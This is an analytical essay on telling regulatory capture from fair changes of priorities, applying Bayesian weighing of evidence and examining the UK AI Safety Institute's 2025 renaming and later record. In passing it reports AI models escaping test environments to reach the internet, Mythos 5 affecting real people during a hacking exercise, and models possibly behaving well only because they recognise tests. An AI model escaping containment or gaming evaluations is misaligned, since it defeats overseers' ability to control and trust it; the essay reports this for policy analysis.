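The direction test is whether an agenda changed after the evidence did and in the same direction. Suppose the coalition shifted its agenda in January 2026 and explained that catastrophic risk now seemed less likely. That explanation would fail the test, because the UK institute had published its results on more capable models a month earlier and no comparable evidence pointed the other way.

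If the coalition instead explained that better-funded groups now did the same work, the abilities of the latest models would be irrelevant, and the critic would have to check whether those groups had grown before the vote. The test therefore applies to the reason a body gives, and a body that gives no reason makes itself hard to defend. If the stated reason is a change of values, there is no evidence to compare the shift with.

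The test is awkward for people who shifted their priorities toward catastrophic risk early in 2023, before most of the measurements existed. They can answer that forecasts are also evidence, and that an institution that waits for an accident acts too late. This is a good answer if they wrote down what they expected and why, so that others can compare their forecasts with what happened. Campaigners who warned about job losses before employment figures showed any can use the same defence.

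A critic should date evidence from when the people deciding could have known about it, which may be before it was published or well after the test that produced it. One of the four break-ins in Anthropic's tests happened in January 2026, but the company didn't identify it until August. Before December 2025, AISI shared its results mainly inside government and with AI companies, so officials could have acted on evidence that outsiders had not seen. A body that relies on private evidence should at least let someone independent confirm that the evidence existed at the time.

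The test also does not show how far an agenda should move. In the example, a fall in the probability from 2% to 1.1% leaves the order of priorities unchanged, while a further fall to 0.9% reverses it. A coalition could therefore be right to shift its agenda a lot after minor new evidence, or not to shift it after major new evidence.

Failing the test discredits a body's justification, but the critic still has to connect the shift to a stronger partner.

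### When experts disagree

The test works best when people agree on which way the evidence moved, and in AI they often don't. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, but they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum, the dispute is over whether training had improved the models or the models had become aware of being tested. If training explains the change, alignment work is succeeding, but if awareness does, the tests are becoming less trustworthy and a coalition might want to assign more people to loss-of-control risks.

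People also disagreed about what the earlier break-ins meant. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts a criticism that Anthropic had told Congress in a letter that such incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. The company later walked back the letter. A misconfiguration explains how the models reached the internet, but not what they did there.

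Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, describes the science of loss of control as "nascent". Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. They also can't easily tell whether a model scores well because it behaves safely or only because it was trained to do well on the tests. Honest experts can therefore read the same evidence differently, though some readings are better than others.

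They can also agree about a study and still draw different conclusions, because they started from different beliefs. By Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies the odds of a catastrophe by the same factor for everyone who agrees on what the evidence shows:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this evidence if a catastrophe is coming ÷ chance of it if not)

Suppose the coalition's members see a reassuring test result. A member who starts with a 2% probability of catastrophe falls below 1%, the threshold under which present harms take priority, if the result was slightly more than twice as likely in a safe world as in one heading for catastrophe. A member who starts at 10% falls below it only if the result was more than 11 times as likely. If both judge it to be five times as likely, the first should switch to present harms and the second should not. The two can therefore vote differently even if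 neither has ignored the evidence or been bought.

### Who pays for the measurements

A stronger partner can also influence which evidence exists. Suppose the coalition's partner pays for three studies of faulty welfare software and doesn't renew funding for the study of loss of control. A year later, all the coalition's new evidence concerns welfare software. The members then shift their priorities in the direction the evidence supports, so they pass the direction test. A donor who fears a catastrophe could produce the opposite result by paying only for tests of dangerous models.

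Much of the evidence on catastrophic risk comes from companies or depends on their cooperation. Anthropic could veto or redact the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, although it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. It did redact a longer study of how AI is speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. That may well be true, but readers can't check how METR reached its conclusions.

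In its study of four companies, METR let participants withdraw silently before they approved any private information for publication. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with companies affected such judgments. However, it stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the final report.

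Gyges (2026), a harsher critic, answers the question in the title of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with an unqualified no. Gyges cites METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Kwak would expect cultural capture under these conditions.

METR does not seem to simply defer to companies, however. When it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 case that automated research posed very little risk, it judged the evidence inadequate and found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because of evidence from elsewhere. If a reviewer criticizes a company's reasoning but repeatedly agrees that the risk is low, the reviewer could be too friendly, or the risk could be low. One review by people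 with the same access and no ties to the company would help settle which it is better than more reviews by METR.

The search for evidence matters as much as the review of it. Anthropic's first scan for break-ins covered about 141,000 test transcripts and missed the set that contained the fourth incident. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts, which few outsiders could have run, found nothing else as serious. Research on present harms has similar gatekeepers. For example, a welfare agency that wrongly stops payments may hold the only complete record of its mistakes. When a body says there is no evidence of a problem, a critic should ask how hard anyone has looked and who could have paid for a wider search.

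One protection is to state in advance which findings would change the agenda. The coalition could announce that it will add two people to loss of control if a model passes a particular test, and two to welfare software if an audit finds more than a given number of wrongful decisions. A partner would then find it harder to choose an interpretation after seeing the results. Companies similarly set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but they can revise them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes an "updated threshold" for automated AI research, and METR thought the company's July models might have crossed a warning line on the same subject. An update may be an improvement, so a critic should compare the findings with both the old threshold and the new one.

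## Which signs separate capture from a fair change of priorities?

Critics who suspect that the larger partner captured the coalition usually have to rely on several smaller signs, such as a plan that the partner's officer drafted or a researcher who left after objecting, because they rarely find an email that proves it. Such a sign is evidence of capture only if it appears more often after capture than after a fair change of priorities. People who study AI policy have collected many signs of corporate influence, but they have seldom checked how often the same signs appear without capture.

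### What interviews and news reports show

Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that both goes against the public interest and results from influence that industry exerted on policymakers through particular mechanisms. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI models.

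Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the interviews and included workshops where companies framed which AI risks policymakers should worry about. Advocacy ranged from private meetings to dinners. Academic capture worked largely through research funding, and information management included withholding facts about training data. The interviewer showed the experts a table of mechanisms before asking which mattered most, so how often each mechanism came up partly reflects what was in the table.

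Most of the experts did not think US policy on general-purpose AI reflected capture at the time, though many worried about how much influence industry had. These answers are consistent, because a company can try to set an agenda without producing a policy that harms the public. The experts also named 14 goals for AI regulation, including preventing harm (mentioned in 15 interviews), innovation, competitiveness, privacy and community empowerment. Someone who cares most about innovation might welcome a light rule that someone else regards as proof of capture. Wei and colleagues warn that accusations of capture can be premature while people are still debating the rules.

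*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger collection of signs. It sorts corporate tactics into 27 mechanisms and identifies 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common kinds were attempts to shape public debate and knowledge, and evasion of existing laws. Companies and officials often justified such conduct by arguing that regulation stifles innovation or is red tape.

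The researchers drew 25 of the articles at random from 100 they had shared in a private forum, a pool deliberately made up of articles about regulation and attempts to control the narrative. They found the other 75 by searching Google News for coverage of AI policy around three international AI summits and the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. The search returned 24,629 results, from which they kept only Reuters stories with words such as "OpenAI", "Musk", "antitrust" or "regulation" in their titles. They then selected 181 of these by title and sampled from those.

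The choice of articles made a large difference. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the forum but 3% of those from Reuters, and the revolving door between government and industry appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. Neither source gives a good estimate of how common these tactics are in AI policy, because editors decide what to report and private meetings seldom make the news.

Coding the articles also took a lot of judgement. Two researchers read each article independently and chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, shared at least one for another 44, and had none in common for 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped any label that one of them still thought the evidence didn't support. For example, one researcher had labelled a partnership between the French AI company Mistral and a German defence start-up as economic coercion of government, but they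 removed the label after deciding that coercion required an explicit threat. This made the final labels more careful, but another team might have settled the same disagreements differently.

The results are a useful catalogue of what to look for, and they show which tactics journalists report together and which arguments accompany them. They can't show whether a tactic worked. In The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, the law professor Cary Coglianese points out that influence, unlike lobbying, can't be observed, because it depends on what officials would have done without the lobbying. A count of tactics records a minister's meeting with a company the same way whether the minister rejects the company's proposal or gives in.

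Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show causal effects on regulatory outcomes, and suggest using the results to form hypotheses. One of the researchers said in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* that they could not draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens losing their say. That caution fits the evidence better than the paper's conclusion, where the researchers treat widespread capture as a finding and urge policymakers to respond to it as an emergency. They labelled 11 of the Reuters articles "no capture", but had no separate sample of fair policy changes to check for the same tactics.

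In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) compared how companies and other groups cited evidence in 2,664 public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, companies cited less evidence, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. One would expect the opposite if companies were using these comments to overwhelm officials with technical material. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone allow companies to control what regulators know. Companies could still do so in private or before a proposal exists, which is when the coalition's partner did its drafting.

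### How to weigh a sign

*Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) explains how to weigh evidence about a single, unrepeatable event. A researcher assumes that one explanation is true and asks how surprising the evidence would be, then does the same for a rival explanation. Under Bayes' rule, a critic who suspects capture multiplies the prior odds of capture by how many times more likely a sign is after capture than after a fair change. A sign that appears after 60% of captures and 20% of fair changes therefore triples the odds of capture. Even a sinister-looking sign doesn't change the odds if it appears after 60% of both.

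The method is especially helpful with testimony. Fairfield and Charman imagine a presidential adviser who says that a legislature passed a pension reform because the president explained it well to the public. The adviser would probably say this if it were true, but might also say it if the president's staff had bribed the legislators. The researcher should therefore ask how likely the adviser would be to say this under each explanation, rather than whether the adviser is reliable in general.

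A director's claim that a grant had no influence is weak evidence, because almost any director would make it. An admission that she let the partner's draft stand to protect the grant would be much stronger evidence, since she would have little reason to invent it. An accusation from a member who lost the argument falls somewhere in between. She may know things that outsiders don't, but Yackee (2022) argues in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* that people who lose policy disputes are more inclined to call the process captured.

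### Eight signs

Nobody has measured how often most signs appear after capture and after fair changes, so the ratings in the table are judgements. The ratings mostly concern whether a partner caused the shift, so a critic would still need a defensible account of what the priorities should have been to meet Carpenter's test.

| Sign | After capture | After a fair change |
|---|---|---|
| The body gives no reason that outsiders can check | Often | Sometimes |
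| The shift came before the evidence cited for it | Sometimes | Rarely |
| The partner wrote the plan and members barely changed it | Often | Sometimes |
| The partner gained | Nearly always | Often |
| Objectors lost their posts or their say | Sometimes | Rarely |
| The budget contradicts the announcement | Sometimes | Rarely |
| The body cannot easily change back | Often | Sometimes |
| The partner gave up nothing it wanted | Often | Sometimes |

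Nearly every body that changes direction publishes some explanation, so a critic should look at how specific it is. The coalition's statement that it had broadened its work to reflect the full range of AI's effects would fit either capture or a fair change of priorities. A statement that three named groups now employ 40 people on loss of control is riskier to make, because anyone can count the staff. Still, a director may prefer a vague explanation because they have something to hide or just because they are busy. A body that handles secret intelligence may also have good reasons for the change that it can't publish.

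If a shift's timing fails the direction test, that is strong evidence against the body's explanation. Good timing is much weaker evidence for the explanation, because a partner that already wants a change can wait for a convenient finding.

A policy executive at a European think tank, interviewed by Wei and colleagues, thought the drafting stage, before a proposal exists, was potentially the most important because it determines what the law looks like. However, small organizations often let a partner write the first draft because the partner has more staff or knows the subject better. A critic should compare that draft with the final plan. The partner's authorship is weak evidence of capture if the members rewrote half the draft and considerably stronger evidence if they changed only the date, although members sometimes leave a draft alone because it is good.

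A record that a body heard its critics is weaker evidence of fairness than it seems. Tran and colleagues cite Love's study of 854 US federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, which found that agencies made no accompanying change to the binding text in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a public comment. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to build a record they can defend in court. A captured coalition could hold a hearing for similar reasons. It would be better evidence of fairness if an objection changed the plan or received a published answer that addressed its main point.

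Removing objectors is more suspicious, but the critic has to show why they were removed. Four of the coalition's researchers moved to other work in both histories, because any cut to work on catastrophic risk would have meant reassigning someone. The reassignments would suggest capture if the director moved only the researchers who had argued with the partner and kept equally specialized colleagues who had stayed quiet.

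If the coalition says that catastrophic risk remains its top priority while moving most of the staff elsewhere, the mismatch suggests that someone wanted to hide the change. Members who had openly agreed on it would have little reason to do that. If the coalition instead announces a shift toward access but the staff keep doing the same work, it may have changed its language to please the partner. Its agenda has not been captured, though, because there has been no lasting change in its work. A budget that matches the announcement doesn't help the critic much, since both a captor and sincere members would want the money to move.

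Reversibility becomes a useful sign later, when the partner leaves or the evidence changes. If the members moved four people because better-funded groups were covering catastrophic risk, they should reconsider when those groups close, even if the partner objects. If the partner leaves while those groups are still working, the members should keep the new split. A coalition that does the opposite in both situations is probably choosing its priorities to suit its funding. This check can fail, though, because a coalition that has lost its specialists may be unable to return to its old work, whatever its reason for the shift.

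A partner's sacrifices are easy to misread too. The partner in the coalition's first history paid two-thirds of the budget, which gave it influence. The partner in the other history paid the same amount but gave up the chance to attach conditions or threaten to leave, which is better evidence that it wasn't buying an agenda. Companies that support rules for themselves raise a similar problem. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors have to pay for it too. A critic should therefore ask what the partner gave up compared with its rivals, and whether it gave up anything it wanted from the body. Even a partner that gave up a lot can capture a coalition, because its sacrifice may show only that it was sincere.

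### Why the partner's gain is weak evidence

A partner's gain is weak evidence of capture, although critics often begin with it because it is usually the easiest sign to find. Partners choose whom to work with, so they also gain from most fair changes. A charity that cares about faulty welfare software will look for a coalition already interested in the problem, and it will gain if the members later decide for themselves to do more about it. The same former congressional staffer said that industry groups can support people who "genuinely have ideological commitments" like their own, instead of paying anyone to change their mind. If partners gained after 96% of captures and 80% of fair changes, for example, a gain would be only 1.2 times as likely after a capture as after a fair change.

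In drug regulation, for example, larger companies tend to get faster approvals from the US Food and Drug Administration, which could look like capture. *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) tested several explanations on 766 drugs submitted between 1979 and 2000. It attributed the advantage mainly to the agency's familiarity with large firms from their earlier applications, and to its preference for the first companies to offer a drug for a given disease. Familiarity could itself involve capture, since Kwak's cultural capture also works through relationships. But a reviewer who has read a company's last ten applications may simply need less time to read the next one. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) makes the more general point that an apparent advantage need not come from capture, using a mathematical model of a regulator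 that learns about products over time and responds to political pressure.

It can even be unclear whether a partner gained. In The Regulatory Review, Coglianese describes a hypothetical industry that persuades a regulator to weaken a proposed rule, cutting the industry's costs from tens of billions of dollars to billions. The industry is better off than under the original proposal but worse off than with no regulation. A critic and a defender could therefore agree on the figures and still disagree about whether the industry benefited.

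Finding that the partner did not gain is much more informative. In the same invented figures, the partner fails to gain after 4% of captures and 20% of fair changes, so this finding favours a fair change by 5 to 1. A defender who shows that the shift left the partner worse off therefore has stronger evidence than a critic who shows that the partner benefited.

### The odds for the coalition

Suppose a critic thinks that about one in three shifts like the coalition's is due to capture, so the starting odds of capture are 1 to 2. The critic considers only two explanations, capture and a fair change, and finds three signs. The chances in the table are invented.

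| What the critic finds | Chance after capture | Chance after a fair change | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner's officer wrote the plan and members barely changed it | 60% | 20% | 3 to 1 |
| The annual report justifies the shift in the partner's own phrases | 50% | 25% | 2 to 1 |
| The partner gained | 96% | 80% | 1.2 to 1 |

If the signs are independent, the critic can multiply the ratios:

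1/2 × 3 × 2 × 1.2 = 3.6

The odds of capture are now 3.6 to 1, which is a probability of 3.6 ÷ 4.6, or about 78%.

But the signs are not independent. If the partner's officer wrote the plan, the director would probably reuse its phrases in the annual report whether or not the partner had captured the coalition. Suppose that, once the critic knows who wrote the plan, the chance of finding the phrases is 72% after capture and 60% after a fair change. The phrases then add a ratio of only 1.2 to 1:

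1/2 × 3 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 2.16

The probability of capture falls to about 68%. Fairfield and Charman warn about this kind of double counting. An interview and an earlier newspaper article that tell the same story may not be independent evidence, because the person interviewed may have read the article. Ten news stories about one leaked memo in an AI dispute likewise don't count as ten separate signs of capture.

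The verdict also depends on the starting odds, as it did for the members who weighed a reassuring test result. Together, the three signs favour capture by 4.32 to 1 after the correction. Someone who started at even odds would now put the probability of capture at 81%, but someone who started at 1 to 10 would put it at 30%. For this reason, Fairfield and Charman suggest, as one option, reporting the ratio and letting readers supply their own starting odds. They also suggest that decisive evidence should favour one explanation over another by roughly 1,000 to 1, far more than the coalition's critic has.

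One strong sign could raise the probability of capture much further. Suppose critics would find an email in which the partner tells its officer to steer the coalition after 20% of captures but only 0.2% of fair changes. Finding the email would multiply the odds of capture by 100, from 2.16 to 1 to 216 to 1, a probability above 99%. Failing to find it would lower the probability only from 68% to about 63%, because critics would find no such email after most captures. A critic would usually do better to spend a month looking for one document like this than to collect another five signs that are nearly as common after fair changes.

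The calculation also leaves out explanations other than capture and a fair change. Fairfield and Charman insist on naming specific rival explanations, because the same evidence can be strong against one and weak against another. In a Chilean case, they asked why the right-wing opposition accepted the repeal of a tax break for the rich in 2005. Government informants said that the right had blocked the repeal every previous time it came up. They judged this evidence about 1,000 times as likely if the president's public appeal to equality had changed the right's position as if Chile's political institutions had encouraged compromise, since those institutions had not changed. But the evidence was only about twice as likely under the appeal explanation as it would be if the right's supporters had come to have less money at stake.

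In the coalition's case, a third explanation is neglect. Its members may have been too busy to read the plan, and the partner's officer may have left out the study on loss of control without meaning to steer anyone. Suppose that neglect is as likely as capture before considering the evidence, so the odds of capture, a fair change and neglect are 1 to 2 to 1. Suppose also that neglect would produce the partner's draft and phrases as often as capture would, and the partner's gain as often as a fair change would. The probabilities become 44% for capture, 20% for a fair change and 36% for neglect. The critic has good reason to doubt that the change was fair, but capture is less likely than not.

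Fairfield and Charman caution that such numbers can make vague judgements look more precise than they are. They find the method more useful for finding where people disagree. For example, a defender of the coalition might say that the partner's draft favours capture by only 1.5 to 1, because small groups often ask larger ones to write their plans. The critic and the defender could then check how other small coalitions write their plans. The ratio they agree on should also apply when the partner is a donor who fears a catastrophe, unless someone shows that such donors' drafts reach fair coalitions more or less often than other partners' drafts do.

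## What did renaming the UK AI Safety Institute change?

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias. He also said its work would not change. Some critics thought the government had given up on protecting people whom AI already harms, and at least one journalist thought it had given up on addressing the danger of losing control of AI. The institute's founding document and its record up to November 2026 settle part of this dispute.

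### The remit in 2023

The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled them telling him that AI was improving ever faster and would greatly affect employment, national security and the work of government (The Star, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026). He said the institute would explore risks "from social harms like bias and misinformation, through to the most extreme risks" (The Independent, *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*).

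Michelle Donelan, Kyle's predecessor at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), presented the plan to Parliament that November. In DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the mission is to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Under the heading "Evaluation Priorities" are four areas:

- abilities that could help people do harm, such as cybercrime or work on chemical and biological weapons;
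- effects on society, including manipulation, loss of privacy, biased outputs and systemic discrimination;
- the strength of the safeguards on AI systems;
- loss of control, including models that deceive their operators or copy themselves.

This plan was more formal than a speech but was not a statute. Ministers wrote that the institute would adjust its activities within its mission, so Kyle had room to reorder them. But the ministers also expected the four areas to expand as the institute grew, so a reader in 2023 would have had little reason to expect one of them to shrink.

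The plan also defined "AI security" narrowly, as protecting AI systems from attack and theft. Kyle used "security" in a much wider sense that included weapons, fraud and child sexual abuse. The new name is therefore a poor guide to how much the work narrowed.

### Continuity or change?

Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February, days after an international AI summit in Paris. The institute would run a new criminal misuse team jointly with the Home Office (the interior ministry) and work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to the UK government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. In the same release, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus "from the start has been on security".

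Ten days later, Kyle (2025) again presented the change as continuity in a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, writing that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". A DSIT spokesperson was blunter, claiming in UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a ‘downgrade’ of ethics standards* that bias and freedom of speech "have never been priorities for the Institute".

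The spokesperson's claim about bias is hard to reconcile with the 2023 plan, which listed biased outputs and discrimination as priorities. Meyer (2025) adds in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the institute had invited grant applications on AI that reinforces bias or manipulates public opinion. Hogarth's version is easier to defend, because a list of priorities doesn't show how staff spent their time, and they may have worked mostly on dangerous abilities all along. The 2023 plan never mentioned freedom of speech, so Kyle was ruling out work that the plan had not assigned.

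On the day of the statement, Kyle (2025) also wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology. The letter is more useful than the statement because it gives reasons for the change. He said the new name brought the institute "into line with public expectations", but cited no survey. He also pointed to a clear rise over 18 months in the AI abilities most relevant to national security, which the institute's later test results support. Rising cyber abilities are a reason to do more security work, but they don't show that bias had become less serious.

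Kyle's best reason was that his department dealt with bias elsewhere. He cited the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for discrimination, and work on AI assurance, which he said ensures that the economy adopts AI safely and responsibly. This argument from neglectedness could justify moving the institute's staff to something else. But developing remedies doesn't test the most advanced models for bias, and Kyle didn't say who would do that testing. Meyer asked the government who would monitor bias from then on, and had received no answer when the article appeared.

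### The critics

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, said he was "deeply concerned" that the government had cut bias out of the institute's scope. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that neglecting such risks could turn the public against AI. Kyle held nearly the opposite view of what the public expected, and neither man offered polling to support his position.

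Birtwistle also told Meyer about a finding that AI systems "can amplify social and political biases", causing concrete harm. The finding seems to come from the 2025 International AI Safety Report. Kyle cited the same report in his statement and letter, but for its warning that risks may come "from the models themselves".

Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the change a "disappointing downgrade" of ethics. He feared that if the government stopped asking what data companies use to train their models, the largest internet platforms would decide that alone. His concern has some basis in the 2023 plan, which lists ways to check training data for bias among its examples of possible research.

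The AI Now Institute, an American research group, objected to the partnership with the defence laboratory, which it saw as a sign that the government was shifting its attention to military and security uses of AI. The partnership was less of a break than this suggests, because Donelan had already planned for the institute to draw on defence and national security specialists, though Kyle clearly wanted closer ties. According to the AI Security Institute, a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, later served as its interim director.

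Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that promotes the use of data and AI, objected for the opposite reason. In ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), she said the government should have created an "AI Solutions Institute" to spread good ways of using AI, but she thought it was "doubling down" on narrow risks. Bhatti disliked the institute's focus and Hogarth was proud of it, but they agreed that it was already narrow before Kyle spoke.

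Meyer concluded that the institute no longer seemed to be focusing on AI "running amok", which was his most alarming conclusion for people who worry about catastrophe. This was a reasonable reading on the day, because the press release named weapons, cyberattacks and crime but not loss of control. Kyle brought the subject back in a statement and a letter, both published after the article. He wrote that the full extent of the risks from models themselves was unknown, that the country must not ignore them, and that the institute would be critical to dealing with them.

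### What the institute did next

Staffing and funding figures for each subject before and after February 2025 do not seem to be public. The best available comparison is between what ministers told the institute to do and what it then did.

| Subject | 2023 plan | February 2025 | Later record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, chemical and biological misuse | Priority | Priority | Regular tests |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not named | Subjects for the institute, with a new criminal misuse team | Criminal misuse on a minister's list, October 2025 |
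| Loss of control | Priority | Missing from the press release, but in Kyle's statement and letter | Research, tests and a warning to the prime minister |
| Manipulation of opinion | Priority | Not named | Large experiments on persuasion |
| Bias and discrimination | Priority | Ruled out as a focus | Absent from the minister's list, October 2025 |

Work on loss of control continued after the renaming. Three months later, the institute was studying the autonomous behaviour of models, according to techUK (2025), a trade association. In October 2025 Baroness Lloyd, a government minister, listed "risks from autonomous systems" among its subjects, in an answer collected in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute*. In the institute's 2026 hacking exercise, Anthropic's Mythos 5 went beyond the test and affected real people, the kind of behaviour that a body without an interest in loss of control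 might not have examined closely. The institute also reports more than £15 million in grants for research into solutions, but that figure covers several subjects and doesn't show how much went to alignment.

Some work on society also continued. techUK described research into widespread social disruption and AI's power to influence opinion. The AI Security Institute later featured its large experiments on how chatbots persuade people, published in *Science*. Meyer's report that the institute was no longer monitoring societal risks was therefore too broad.

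Bias seems to be the only priority that was dropped. Lloyd's answer doesn't mention it, which is weak evidence on its own because ministers' lists are rarely complete, but the omission matches what Kyle had announced. Staff may still have come across bias while testing models for something else.

The renaming spared catastrophic risk but changed which present harms the institute covered. Kyle replaced discrimination, which often involves a public agency or an employer, with crime, and the institute got a new team for crimes such as fraud and AI-generated images of child abuse. The institute became a possible ally for a pensioner whom a fraudster deceives with a cloned voice, but stopped being one for a person who wrongly loses welfare payments because of faulty software. Whether that was a good exchange depends partly on who else was helping each of them.

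### The loss of access in 2026

The institute is not a regulator and can test companies' models only if they give it access. This was a weakness before the renaming. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, a parliamentary committee found in a 2024 report that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, despite an agreement at the Bletchley summit.

The problem returned in September 2026, when the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute and the leader of the Liberal Democrats raised the matter in Parliament (AJ Bell, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*). Reports then emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined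 to submit a model.

*White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared them with partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes "Because they're American companies" as a blunter reason for letting American officials review the models first.

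The Trump administration dropped the request. News of the reversal came on 11 October, about 17 days after the first reports, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day the British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, following work with the developers and the US government, but he did not say what that work involved.

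The episode matters for the capture charge because it shows how much power others have over the institute. Washington could cut off the institute's newest evidence with a request to two companies, without changing its remit. But having that power in 2026 does not prove that anyone used it in 2025. The reported request also concerned who would test the models first, not which risks the British testers should study. If Kyle narrowed the remit to please Washington, doing so did not make the institute's access secure, though that does not rule out a bargain.

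### The warning about control

After access returned, the government put more emphasis on loss of control. Under the measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), it will consider how to protect hospitals and utilities from AI systems that evade human oversight. It may do this through a cyber security bill already before Parliament. Officials also began planning how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually prepare for.

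On 29 November the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. The next day, Burnham read out two passages to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs (Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). In one passage, the directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence that this was speeding up development. They said it was highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI could eventually build better AI without human involvement.

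In the other passage, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that AI's abilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they again stressed their uncertainty. The warning is still remarkable because the institute was thought to have lost interest in the subject.

Burnham told the committee that humans had to remain in control of AI. He proposed four principles for an international agreement, covering human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and the use of AI for good. None is specifically about discrimination. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the institute will publish details of new international standards before the next meeting of the G20 group of large economies. The government also put another £500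 million into AI testing, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. It gave no separate figure for the institute, so the money is poor evidence of the institute's priorities.

A critic who suspects companies of capturing the institute in 2025 should examine this shift just as closely. Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the date on the letter, and he told the committee that his intervention had come partly from conversations with the labs. Company leaders had also been present when the idea of the institute first came up. However, the November warning passes the direction test. METR had already found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated AI research. Burnham's contacts with the labs are a reason to check the evidence, but they don't invalidate it.

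### Was it capture?

The institute had no statute, so the fairest standard is whether an elected government changed its priorities openly and gave honest reasons. Kyle had the authority to make the change, announced it publicly and explained it to Parliament. But his explanation was poor on bias. He never showed that bias had become less of a problem or that someone else would test advanced models for it, and his department denied that it had ever been a priority. To show that this was capture, a critic also has to establish that a stronger party got him to make the change.

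There is less reason to suspect Anthropic of influencing the change. Kyle announced the new name and a partnership with the company in the same press release. The partnership was to explore using Anthropic's Claude models in public services. However, another government unit had worked on that agreement, and ministers said they wanted similar ones with other companies. Ministers often announce good news alongside a speech, so the shared date is weak evidence of influence. Anthropic might have welcomed less scrutiny of bias, but it was still subject to tests for dangerous abilities, which could embarrass it more.

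Later job moves add little evidence of capture. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic while still chairing a public research funder. Her complaint was serious, but it concerned the funder, not the institute. Sunak also became an adviser to Anthropic. The UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* found no suggestion that he had made decisions in office in expectation of the role. As prime minister, he had also given the institute its work on bias, so his job at Anthropic is especially poor evidence that the company had that work removed.

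The strongest case for capture is that Britain was aligning itself with Washington. In the week of the renaming, the US vice president, JD Vance, told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Britain then joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration, and Meyer thought the institute's new mission was part of a strategy of aligning with President Trump. The phrase about freedom of speech fits this reading well. Kyle had no obvious domestic reason to disclaim work that the institute's plan had never included, but the disclaimer would have reassured American officials who were hostile to diversity programmes and suspicious of anything resembling censorship.

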